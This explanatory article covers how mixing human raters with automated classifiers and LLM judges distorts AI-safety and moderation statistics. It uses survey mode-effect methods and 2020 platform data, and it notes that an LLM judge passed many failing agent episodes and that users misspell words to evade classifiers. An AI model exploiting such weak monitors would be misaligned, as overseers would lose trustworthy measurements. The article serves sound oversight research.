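# Mixing Automated Classifiers and Human Raters in One AI Oversight Dataset

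## Why a label depends on who or what assigns it

Companies that run chatbots, social networks and AI agents monitor them by labelling. A person or a program compares an output, a post or an action with a written rule and records whether it broke the rule. Safety teams, regulators and researchers look at weekly or monthly figures calculated from these labels, such as the share of chatbot answers that gave dangerous advice. People once did most of the labelling, but software now does much of it. Many datasets contain both kinds of label, as in this invented extract from a monitoring log.

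| Week | Item | Label | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot reply about a medicine dose | harmless | person |
| 1 | Post about a local election | violation | person |
| 1 | Chatbot reply about picking a lock | harmless | classifier |
| 9 | Chatbot reply about a medicine dose | violation | classifier |
| 9 | Post about a football match | harmless | classifier |
| 9 | AI agent deletes a customer's record | violation | person |

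Anyone who counts violations per week without checking who or what assigned each label assumes that "violation" always means the same thing. If it doesn't, the weekly counts can show a false rise in harm or hide a real one.

Real datasets that mix automated and human decisions can be very large. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, companies record their moderation decisions in a public database run by the European Commission. The Commission counted about 3.8 billion records over six months, 43% of them fully automated decisions. Its *Research API* documentation lists a field for whether each decision was automated, so a careful analyst can at least separate the two. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at the chipmaker NVIDIA to train safety filters. Its labels on chatbot replies can also be separated by source, because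 a public copy, the *Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset 2.0*, has a column for this with values such as "human" and "llm_jury".

### Judges and their errors

A human rater is a person who assigns a label or score under written rules. A classifier is any automated system that does the same, from a small trained model to a prompted large language model. A model judge is a large language model that grades the output of an AI system. Survey researchers call the channel of an interview, such as telephone or web, its "mode". By analogy, the judgment mode of a label is the kind of judge that assigned it, either a human rater or a classifier.

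Dividing labels into human and automated is coarse, because an automated label also depends on which classifier assigns it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as labellers on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that any two of them disagreed on 10–20% of items, even when both came from the same family.

Prevalence is the share of items, or of views of items, that truly break a given rule. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true violations that a judge labels as violations. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the judge labels as violations. Precision is the share of items labelled as violations that truly are violations. Measuring any of these requires a reference label to stand in for the truth, usually set by experts or by several raters together.

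Suppose 1% of 100,000 items break the rule. Human raters have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Human raters | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| Harmless items flagged, of 99,000 | 198 | 990 |
| Total flagged | 998 | 1,890 |
| Measured rate | 1.00% | 1.89% |
| Precision | 80% | 48% |

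The classifier catches more of the real violations, but more than half of the items it flags are harmless. This happens because its 1% false positive rate applies to 99,000 harmless items, while its sensitivity applies to only 1,000 violations.

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is nearly useless here because a judge that marked every item harmless would score 99.0%, slightly higher than the classifier's 98.9%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) objects on this ground to the Act's requirement that platforms report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, and argues for precision and recall instead.

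### The measured rate and the false trend

The arithmetic in the table follows one equation. Write π for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. The rate that a judge reports, m, is

$$m = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

The first term is the violations it catches, and the second is the harmless items it flags by mistake. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation for violations on Pinterest, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for model judges that mark answers as correct. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) credits the political scientists Hopkins and King with showing earlier that counting even an accurate classifier's labels gives biased estimates of each category's share.

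Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect judge overstates a low violation rate and understates a high one. Missed violations and false positives cancel out at a prevalence of f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the false positive rate and s is the share of violations caught. For the classifier in the example, this is about 9%, and it overstates any prevalence below that. For the human raters it is just under 1%, which is why their 998 flags look so close to the truth, even though they missed 200 violations and wrongly flagged 198 harmless items. When violations are rarer, false positives outnumber misses. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% is enough to make roughly half of all measured violations false.

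Now let a share a of the items go to the classifier and the rest to human raters, at random. With m_H for the human rate and m_C for the classifier's, the table as a whole gives

$$m = (1-a)\,m_H + a\,m_C$$

When the classifier handles 20% of the items, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1.00% + 0.2 × 1.89%, or about 1.18%. Some months later it handles 80%, and the measured rate is 1.71%. The measured rate has risen by 45%, although the true prevalence stayed at 1% and neither the rule nor the accuracy of either judge changed.

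A change in who assigns the labels can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a new safeguard halves the true violation rate, from 1% to 0.5%, while the classifier's share of the labels rises from 20% to 80%. The measured rate still climbs, from 1.18% to 1.28%, and the team that built the safeguard may well conclude that it failed.

Two judges who report the same total can still be unsafe to mix, because their totals may match at only one prevalence. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested language models as labellers of hateful tweets, and one model, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, exactly the reference rate. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones, and the two errors happened to cancel. At a prevalence of 10%, the same error rates would give a reported rate of about 28%, so the match fails when prevalence changes. Safe mixing requires measurement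 equivalence, meaning that items of the same true standing get the same expected label whatever the mode or group. In the equation, this means both judges need the same s and the same f.

The equation also treats s and f as fixed numbers, but a judge may err more on one language, topic or group of users than on another. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* makes this objection to the usual correction, which solves the equation for the true prevalence and assumes that error rates are the same in every group.

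### Mode effect and selection effect

So far the items went to each judge at random, so the whole gap between 1.00% and 1.89% was a mode effect, a difference in recorded results caused by the mode rather than the items. Most working systems don't allocate items at random, so their results can also differ because each mode got different items or people. That difference is called a selection effect.

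The distinction comes from survey research. *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* (Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues, 2025) separates a survey mode's effect on how people answer from its effect on who answers. Someone may admit to less drinking in front of an interviewer than on a web form, and heavy drinkers may also be more likely to avoid the interviewer. The paper also warns that switching modes between two rounds of a survey can create a false trend.

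When items are assigned selectively, the equation needs a separate prevalence for each judge. Suppose the overall prevalence is still 1% and the error rates are unchanged, but the 20% most suspicious items go to people and the classifier labels the rest. If 4% of the items sent to people are violations, against 0.25% of the rest, the human raters report a violation rate of 3.39% and the classifier reports 1.22%. A reader of the table would conclude that people are stricter by a factor of nearly three, because selection has reversed the sign of the mode effect. On the same items, the classifier flags almost twice as much as people do.

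AEGIS2.0 is a real and more extreme case. Twelve annotators judged whole conversations, but Ghosh and colleagues also needed a separate label for the chatbot's reply. If the annotators had voted the conversation safe, the reply kept that label. If they had voted it unsafe, a jury of three language models decided whether the reply itself was harmful, since the chatbot might have refused an unsafe request. This rule is sensible, but it means that every reply label carried over from the annotators is "safe". Anyone comparing unsafe rates by label source would therefore get 0% for people, whatever their actual standards.

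Splitting the table by mode and analysing each part does not always help either. Tomova and colleagues show that adjusting for mode removes a mode effect when nothing else influences the choice of mode, but can add a new bias when the quantities under study influence that choice. Isolating the mode effect requires either assigning items to modes at random or having both judges label the same items. The second design is called a calibration sample when a classifier and people label a set of items to estimate how they differ, and a parallel run when an old and a new mode label the same items for a period so that a series can be joined.

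### Three ways of mixing

Human raters and classifiers are used interchangeably when either may label any item and the analyst treats their labels as equivalent. Because the two can label the same item differently, the measured rate is subject to a mode effect, an error that grows in proportion to the share of items the classifier labels. If that share stays constant, the rate is wrong but still shows the direction of a change. Comparisons become unreliable when the share drifts over time, or when one product has mostly human labels and another mostly automated ones.

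*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much two automated judges can disagree, even when practitioners commonly treat them as substitutes. AI agents handled 2,160 simulated customer requests to an airline and a shop. One judge compared the final database with a stored correct answer. The other was a language model that read the transcript. When run twice, the model judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the database check failed. A team that switched from the database check to the model judge would have seen its pass rate rise from 53% to 96% with no change in the agents' behavior.

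Fallback means using one mode only when the other is unavailable, too slow or unsure. The classifier's share of the labels then often changes for reasons related to the content. For example, if a violent event sets off more posts than the moderators can handle, the classifier labels the overflow, and the mode effect appears in the same week as a real change in what people post. If the classifier instead hands over the items it is unsure about, people label the hard items and the classifier labels the easy ones, which adds a selection effect.

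*HyPAC* (2026) describes a careful version of such routing, which uses two thresholds to decide which source labels an item. It guarantees with high probability that the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee is weaker when violations are rare, because at a prevalence of 1%, a system that labels everything harmless has an error rate of only 1% even though it misses every violation.

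In triage, the classifier processes every item and people read only those it selects. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a collection of conversations with AI companions, used language models to screen a large dataset, and a trained annotator then labelled the 2,123 conversations that remained after cleaning. Medical researchers call the resulting problem partial verification bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that if only patients with a positive result go on to the definitive test, the first test's sensitivity comes out too high, because nobody finds the cases it missed.

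In the running example, the classifier passes 1,890 items to the human raters. If the raters' error rates stay the same, they confirm about 722. The published rate is then 0.72%, compared with 1.00% when people labelled everything. The raters never see the 100 violations that the classifier missed, so the classifier's sensitivity is 100% when calculated only from the items it passed on.

However, the human error rates probably won't stay the same, because violations make up 1% of the incoming stream but 48% of the queue, and people judge differently when what they are looking for is common. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. As cancerous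 cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. At 10%, taking the majority of seven votes made the misses slightly worse, since a vote amplifies any mistake that most voters make. The students knew the proportions in advance and cells are not policy violations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moderators. Still, sensitivity measured on a random stream doesn't reliably predict how well the same people will detect violations in a triage queue.

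### What serves as truth

All these calculations assumed a known list of true violations. In practice there is only a reference label, usually assigned by a human. Lee and colleagues state in a footnote that they treat the human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that human disagreement is absent or settled by a fixed procedure. This convention is reasonable, but it makes the results depend on the human labels.

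Suppose the human raters and the classifier both label all 100,000 items from the earlier example, their mistakes are independent, and the human labels count as truth. The raters flag 998 items and the classifier also flags about 722 of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 72% when it is really 90%. It also appears to have 1,168 false positives, but 180 of those are real violations that the raters missed. If the classifier's labels count as truth instead, the raters' sensitivity appears to be 38%.

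Medicine has long had this problem. Habibzadeh (2022), in *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test*, describes a test with a true sensitivity of 0.95 that measures only about 0.71 against an imperfect older test. Roughly a third of the older test's positives are healthy people, and each time the new test correctly clears one of them, the result is counted as a miss. The error can also make a test look better than it is. Pavlou and colleagues note that the direction depends on whether the two tests tend to be wrong about the same patients, and a classifier trained on human labels may well make the same mistakes as the people who check it.

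Experts can also disagree about labels. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to mental health prompts. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable value, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the disagreement came from coherent but different approaches rather than carelessness. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and a third gave weight to culture. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores may produce a position that none of them holds. With only three raters, the study can't show how psychiatrists in general divide, but it does show that expert labels can differ for reasons that more training won't fix.

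Im's study shows how much of a reference label comes from annotators' decisions. Two annotators labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automated verdicts, and they disagreed on at least one question in 62 of them. In the first round, they agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with company policy. They then met and decided that an episode complies if its final state does, even if the agent made and corrected missteps along the way. When they judged the episodes again, agreement rose to 74%, partly because both now said "compliant" more often. A judge that penalised a corrected misstep would have been right under the old criterion but wrong under the new one.

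Agreement depends on the question as much as on the rater. The database check matched the annotators' labels 82% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, while the model judge matched them 58% of the time. On policy compliance, the figures were 65% and 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and always answering "compliant" would have scored 69%.

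## How telephone and web surveys measure a mode effect

Web forms cost less than interviewers, much as classifiers cost less than moderators, and many surveys have moved online. Survey researchers therefore had to work out whether a change in their figures came from a real change in the public or from the switch to web forms. Most of the methods they developed also work for labels.

### The Pew experiment

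*From Telephone to the Web* (2015) reports an experiment by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, on its panel of American adults, most of whom answer its surveys online. In the summer of 2014, Pew randomly assigned the panel's web users to a telephone interview or the usual web form. The same 60 questions were answered by 3,003 people, 1,494 by telephone and 1,509 on the web. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, and the gaps ranged from 0 to 18 points.

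| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| "Very satisfied" with family life | 62% | 44% |
| "Very satisfied" with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face "a lot" of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| "Very unfavorable" view of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |
| Lacked money for food in the past year | 20% | 28% |
| Anti-terrorism policy restricts civil liberties too much | 50% | 51% |
| Emailed or texted a friend or relative yesterday | 79% | 79% |

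The 5.5-point average somewhat overstates the effect of mode. For each question, Pew compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the widest gap, whichever gave the larger difference. Chance also inflates the average. If half of all people give an answer, two random groups of 1,500 will differ on it by about 1.5 points on average even when mode has no effect. Most of the gaps below 5 points were too small to distinguish from chance.

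Pew attributes many of the largest gaps to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Someone talking to an interviewer may not want to admit to having an unhappy family or not having enough food. This explanation fits the table well but not every question, since the two groups reported about the same levels of personal happiness and volunteering.

The experiment can't show which answers were true, because that takes an outside record. Pew cites a study in which Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau checked alumni's answers against university records. Alumni who had failed a class were more likely to deny it to a telephone interviewer than on a web form.

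Some gaps between web and telephone answers came from how the options were presented. The web form displayed the option "Never heard of/Not sure" beside each politician, while telephone interviewers accepted that answer but did not offer it. On the web, 44% of people gave no rating of Senator Mitch McConnell, compared with 38% by telephone. A "mode" therefore includes the layout and the list of options as well as the presence of an interviewer.

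The effect also varied between groups. Among Republicans and those leaning Republican, 36% gave Clinton the worst rating by telephone and 53% on the web, while Democrats' unfavorable ratings did not differ by mode. When Pew asked whether black people face a lot of discrimination, white respondents said yes more often by telephone (50%) than on the web (37%), but black respondents said yes less often by telephone (71%) than on the web (86%). Among all respondents, 54% said yes by telephone and 44% on the web. Subtracting this ten-point difference from every telephone result would have moved the white figure closer to its web result and the black figure further from its own.

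### Why chance has to choose the mode

Each person has one answer they would give to a question by telephone (T) and one they would give on the web (W). A survey normally records only one of them. Randomly assigning people to telephone or web makes the two groups alike on average, including in the answers they would have given in the other mode. The difference between the groups' average answers therefore estimates the mode effect.

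If people choose their own mode, the gap has two parts. Writing E for an average, it is

$$E[W \mid \text{chose web}] - E[T \mid \text{chose telephone}] = \big(E[W \mid \text{chose web}] - E[T \mid \text{chose web}]\big) + \big(E[T \mid \text{chose web}] - E[T \mid \text{chose telephone}]\big)$$

The first bracket is the mode effect among people who chose the web, and the second is the selection effect. Both contain the same unknown, which is how those people would have answered by telephone.

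The raw gap between survey modes can be misleading, as the Dutch Health Survey shows. The survey starts on the web and then sends interviewers to people who did not respond. In 2017, 16% of web respondents said they smoked, against 26% of those interviewed face to face. *Decomposition of mode-specific measurement biases and selection biases in health statistics* (Schouten, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) estimated that an interviewer's presence lowered the reported smoking rate by only 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point. On that estimate, nearly the whole gap came from differences in who answered in each mode.

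Random assignment can still leave the two survey groups different, because people can decline to take part. Pew Research Center got almost identical completion rates in the two modes, but the people who completed the survey differed. Even after weighting, 43% of the telephone group had skipped at least one earlier survey, compared with 29% of the web group. The web group also contained more heavy internet users. Among people who went online daily, 36% of the web group and 28% of the telephone group said they used the internet "constantly". When Pew compared people with similar social media habits, this 8-point gap shrank to 5 points.

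*Disentangling mode-specific selection and measurement bias in social surveys* (Buelens, van der Laan and colleagues, 2012) describes an expensive remedy that Statistics Netherlands tried. It assigned 8,800 people at random to a web, paper, telephone or face-to-face survey about crime. Response rates ranged from 29% on the web to 61% face to face. Interviewers then approached nearly the whole sample again, including people who had not responded the first time, and about half took part, whatever their first mode. Their answers gave the statisticians some information about the people missing from the first round, which they used to reweight the first-round responses.

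The reweighting assumes that people who skipped the first round would have answered it like first-round participants with similar second-round answers and official records. Buelens and colleagues say that they cannot formally test this. Their model explained only 17% of the variation in whether someone had been a victim of crime, so the two groups could still differ considerably. They also call the design too costly for ordinary surveys.

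### Asking the same people again

When a survey can't assign people to modes at random, the most direct way to learn how they would have answered in another mode is to ask them again in that mode. In 2022 and 2023, Schouten and colleagues invited 1,078 people who had completed the Dutch Health Survey on the web to answer the same questionnaire face to face four to eight weeks later, and 514 took part. The researchers weighted these 514 to resemble everyone who had been invited and compared their face-to-face answers with the original web answers.

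The mode effect was at most 2 points for simple facts such as visits to the dentist. But when an interviewer asked the questions, the share reporting good health rose by 5.8 points and the share in psychological distress fell by 5.4. Reported use of non-prescribed medicine rose by 15.2 points, which a wish to look good is unlikely to explain. Interviewers said that respondents often asked them what the medicine question covered, and web respondents had no one to ask. Statistics Netherlands has since reworded the question.

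Selection can also hide a mode effect. In the 2017 survey, 79% of web respondents and 81% of face-to-face respondents reported good health, a gap of only 2 points, although the mode effect was nearly 6 points. The interviewers had reached less healthy people, who described their health more favorably than they would have on the web. The comparison is rough because the re-interviews covered only the parts of the population where the modes had differed most, about half of the total.

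A re-interview depends on three assumptions: the first interview doesn't influence the second, the people who refuse the second don't have a different mode effect, and nobody's true situation changes in between. To check for change and for the influence of the first interview, Schouten and colleagues invited another random group to repeat the survey on the web. Most answers barely changed, but the share getting enough moderate exercise fell by 4.6 points even though the mode stayed the same. The researchers judged that shifts like this could be due to chance across so many questions, and did not correct for them. Subtracting the web group's drop would have reduced the estimated mode effect on exercise from −7.7 points to −3.1, only about one standard error from zero.

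In *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data*, Klausch, Schouten and colleagues (2015) argue that memory would undermine a re-interview design only if respondents remembered their first answer and also wanted to repeat it. A longer wait makes remembering less likely, but it gives respondents' circumstances more time to change. Klausch and colleagues also point out that a re-interview can't establish which answers are true. The analyst has to choose one mode as the benchmark and adjust the other to match it, so any error in the benchmark stays in the result.

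### Adding a survey that uses only one mode

Another approach is to work out the missing answer by subtraction. *A Method for Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Surveys* (Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs, 2010) used two Dutch samples from the European Social Survey. People in one sample could choose between a face-to-face interview, a telephone interview and a web form, while everyone in the other was interviewed face to face.

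In the second sample, 60.7% of people said they were "quite interested" in politics. In the first, 25.5% of respondents chose a face-to-face interview, and 67.9% of those gave this answer. The remaining 74.5% answered by telephone or web, and 48.8% of them gave it. If both samples represent the same population, the telephone and web choosers would have given the answer face to face at a rate of

$$\frac{60.7 - 0.255 \times 67.9}{0.745} \approx 58.2\%$$

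The raw gap of 19.1 points therefore splits into a mode effect of 9.4 points (58.2 against 48.8) and a selection effect of 9.7 points (67.9 against 58.2). The selection estimate is so imprecise that it could be zero. This design generally needs large samples to give precise estimates. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues calculate that they would need about 3,300 respondents across both samples, twice as many as they had, to reliably detect a 5-point mode effect on voter turnout.

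Statisticians call the choice of sample an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes which mode people use but is otherwise unrelated to their answers. According to Vannieuwenhuyze and Revilla (2013), in *Evaluating Relative Mode Effects on Data Quality in Mixed-Mode Surveys*, the samples must represent the same population, and a face-to-face interview must work the same way in both.

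They found reason to doubt both conditions. The response rate was 54% in the face-to-face survey but only 46% in the survey that offered a choice of modes, probably because nobody visited the people who chose the web form but never filled it in. Interviewers in one survey also read some questions aloud, while those in the other handed over a paper form for the same questions. The calculation magnifies such mismatches because it divides any error in the comparison figure by the share of people who chose the other modes. If only 10% had chosen them, a 1-point mismatch would have become a 10-point error.

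### Matching people who look alike

The cheapest approach needs no new interviews. The analyst finds telephone respondents who resemble the web respondents in age, education and other characteristics, or gives such people more weight, and uses their answers to estimate what the web respondents would have said by telephone. This works only if these characteristics account for everything that affects both the choice of mode and the answers.

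Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues think this is rarely plausible. People of the same age, sex and education can differ greatly in their interest in politics, and that interest may affect whether they open the door to an interviewer.

*Effects of Mode and Transitioning to a Mixed-Mode (Web/Phone) Design* (Hu, Freedman and Kamens, 2025) combined matching with a randomized experiment. A US survey of people who care for older relatives or friends randomly assigned some caregivers to telephone only and let the others choose between telephone and web. Of the 996 participants who had a choice, 56% used the web. The researchers matched 528 of these web users with 528 people from the telephone-only group who would probably have chosen the web too, judging by their characteristics.

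The matched groups differed significantly on 10% of the 223 questions. The two randomised groups differed on only 3%, partly because nearly half of the people given a choice still used the telephone. When the researchers reweighted the data as if 90% had used the web, the figure rose to 5%. They conclude that analysts can confidently combine the survey's telephone and web answers.

That is good evidence that mixing modes can be safe, though it covers only one questionnaire. The percentages include only statistically significant differences, so they can miss real effects too small to detect in samples of this size. Hu and colleagues also accept that matching may not have removed all the selection effect. The randomised comparison avoids that problem, but it measures the effect of offering a choice, which is smaller than the effect of the web itself.

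The largest mode differences came from three questions about work. The web form listed "retired/doesn't work anymore" as an option, while telephone interviewers recorded it only if someone volunteered it. When the researchers merged that answer with "no", the differences disappeared.

### Two labels for the same item

The missing answer is much easier to get in labelling than in a survey, where respondents may remember their first answer or refuse a second interview. A platform can build a calibration sample by double labelling, in which a human rater and the classifier independently label the same randomly drawn items.

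If prevalence is 1% and mistakes are independent, the error rates from the earlier example would give roughly these results in a random sample of 10,000 items.

| | Classifier: violation | Classifier: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater: violation | 72 | 28 |
| Human rater: harmless | 117 | 9,783 |

The gap of 0.89 percentage points is entirely a mode effect, since both judges saw the same items. The table also shows that the judges disagree on 145 items, in both directions, and someone can read those items to find out why. A survey experiment with separate groups can't provide this information. Pew could see that black and white respondents moved in opposite directions only because it split the results by race.

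Double labelling is also cheap, because the classifier's labels cost little and the main expense is one human label per item. In this example, the standard error of the mode effect is 0.12 points. If each judge labelled a separate random sample of 10,000 items, it would be 0.17 points, and reducing it to 0.12 would take about twice as many labels.

A second human rater who labels the same sample would serve the same purpose as the Dutch group that repeated the survey on the web. With these error rates, two people would disagree on about 72 of the 10,000 items, so about half of the 145 disagreements between person and classifier would be expected between two people anyway. The classifier differs in that its disagreements mostly go one way, whereas those between two equally accurate people would balance out.

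For the design to work, the sample has to come from the whole stream of items rather than from a review queue, and the rater must not see the classifier's label. The rater and the classifier also need the same rule, context and list of possible labels. If raters can choose "unclear" and the classifier can't, some of the measured gap will come from the form, as it did with the retired caregivers.

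The subtraction method can sometimes help with old data that nobody labelled twice. In the earlier example, people labelled the 20% most suspicious items and flagged 3.39% of them as violations, while the classifier flagged 1.22% of the rest. Suppose the platform had also kept a separate random sample labelled only by people, with a violation rate of 1.00%. People would then have flagged (1.00 − 0.2 × 3.39) / 0.8, or about 0.40%, of the items that went to the classifier, which is about a third of the classifier's rate on those items.

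Matching depends on how the platform assigned the items. If the platform recorded its routing rule and assigned items partly at random, an analyst knows exactly why each item went to a person or to the classifier. Survey researchers almost never have this information about their respondents. But if every item above a certain score went to a person and every item below it went to the classifier, there are no comparable items to match.

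### Where the survey analogy fails

A survey mode changes how people answer questions about themselves, whereas a judgment mode changes who judges the same item. Survey researchers can often guess the direction of a mode effect in advance, because people tend to present themselves more favorably to an interviewer. No similar rule holds for classifiers. One classifier may be stricter than human raters and its replacement more lenient, so a team has to measure the gap again whenever the classifier changes.

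Web survey respondents each misreport for their own reasons, but a single classifier can make the same mistake on every post that uses a new slang word. A calibration sample drawn before the word became popular won't reveal the problem, however large it is.

The choice of judge can also change the items being judged. If users learn that a classifier reads their posts, they may misspell banned words to get past it. Double labelling would show how people and the classifier judge the misspelled posts, but not what users would have written if they had expected a human reader. Measuring that would take an experiment like Pew's, in which users are randomly assigned a classifier or a human moderator and know which they have.

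## Classifiers as a fallback for absent moderators in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter sent human moderators home because of the Covid-19 pandemic and left more of the work to software. Classifier performance played no part in the decision, so the switch was a kind of natural experiment in using classifiers as a fallback. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* called it a "forced experiment". The software consisted of machine-learning classifiers that predated the large language models Facebook's owner, Meta, moved to in 2025 and 2026.

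The companies expected mistakes. Michigan Public (2020) reported Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's warning that automated review might make the company "a little less effective" for a while.

### Removals and appeals at YouTube

YouTube's classifiers normally flagged suspicious videos and people decided whether to remove them, except for spam and copies of videos that people had already rejected. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. On 16 March, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some videos without human review, and warned that some of these videos might be harmless.

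The company later explained that it could have removed only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. Instead, it let the software "cast a wider net" and knowingly accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety.

| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
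| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), and the appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first-quarter reinstatement figure follows from YouTube's statement that 25% of appeals succeeded. TheWrap puts first-quarter removals at 5.6 million, which better fits YouTube's phrase "more than double", but WARC (2020), like Tubefilter, gives 6.1 million.

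WARC adds that 6.1 million was about two million below normal, so a comparison with the first quarter makes the rise look larger. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Removals in the second quarter of 2020 were 87% higher than in the previous quarter but only 27% higher than a year earlier.

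In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back, and conceded that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". But YouTube was still relying more on technology in April 2021, because infections were rising in parts of the world (YouTube, 2021).

### Rises and falls at Facebook and Instagram

The switch did not increase every count. The table shows how many pieces of content Facebook and Instagram acted on, mostly by removing them.

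| Content acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |

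Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president responsible for this work, attributed the drops in enforcement against suicide and child exploitation content to the shortage of reviewers. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) explains that reviewers judged this material and also helped the software find identical and near-identical copies. Sending them home therefore weakened the classifiers too.

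The third quarter offers a rough test of his explanation. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that some reviewers had returned by then and that both Instagram counts had gone back to their old level. A temporary drop in harmful posts does not easily explain this pattern, so Instagram very probably missed violations in the spring that it would normally have caught.

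Hate speech actions stayed high when reviewers returned, which suggests that the reviewers' absence was not the main cause of the rise. Rosen attributes the rise to better classifiers, which Facebook had extended to Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian in the first quarter and improved for English, Spanish and Burmese in the second. The 22.5 million actions may include many wrongful removals, but the increase alone is not evidence of them.

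Facebook's count of actions on suicide and self-injury content is harder to interpret. It fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 in the second quarter, but Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) notes that it had been 5 million at the end of 2019. Most of the decline therefore came before the first full quarter in which classifiers filled in for absent moderators.

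The staff shortage also slowed the removal of child sexual abuse pages found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such pages and asks for them to be taken down. Its analysts worked as usual that spring, but the number of pages taken down fell from 14,947 to 1,498 in the month from 16 March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *89% Reduction in Removal of Child Sexual Abuse Webpages During #COVID19* (2020). The delay came after people had already found the pages, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of classifiers.

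Prevalence estimates would have helped to separate changes in content from changes in enforcement. But Facebook prioritized removing content over measuring it, and could not calculate the prevalence of violent and graphic content or of adult nudity for the second quarter. Its first prevalence figure for hate speech, 0.10–0.11% of views, covered the third quarter. In a report for UNESCO, *The "Hate Speech" Policies of Major Platforms During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Pérez (2021) concludes that the available data can't establish whether people posted more hate speech or the platforms' monitoring had changed.

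### What reinstatements reveal about errors

On YouTube, reinstatements doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of removals. These percentages are closer to a minimum error rate than to the actual one, because they include only mistakes that someone appealed, and fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal.

A bolder estimate from these figures assumes that owners of wrongly removed videos were as likely to appeal in the second quarter as in the first, that the same was true of owners of rightly removed videos, and that reviewers decided every appeal correctly. Successful appeals roughly doubled as a share of removals, while failed appeals fell from 2.0% to 1.4%. Under these assumptions, both changes fit only if about 21% of removals were mistakes in the first quarter and 45% in the second. TheWrap's lower count of first-quarter removals raises these estimates to 28% and 53%.

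Neither pair is reliable. YouTube did not issue strikes, the penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for most videos it removed without human review. Owners who had broken the rules therefore had less reason to file an appeal they were likely to lose, which alone could explain why failed appeals became rarer. The true error rate for the second quarter could be almost anywhere between 1.4% and about 50%.

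A quarter's reinstatements may also include videos removed in an earlier quarter, because owners have 30 days to appeal and Google's *Transparency Report* counts each reinstatement in the quarter when it happens. In a later quarter, YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos. Reinstatements equaled 0.8% of removals, close to the figure for early 2020, although owners appealed almost twice as often and only 15% of appeals succeeded.

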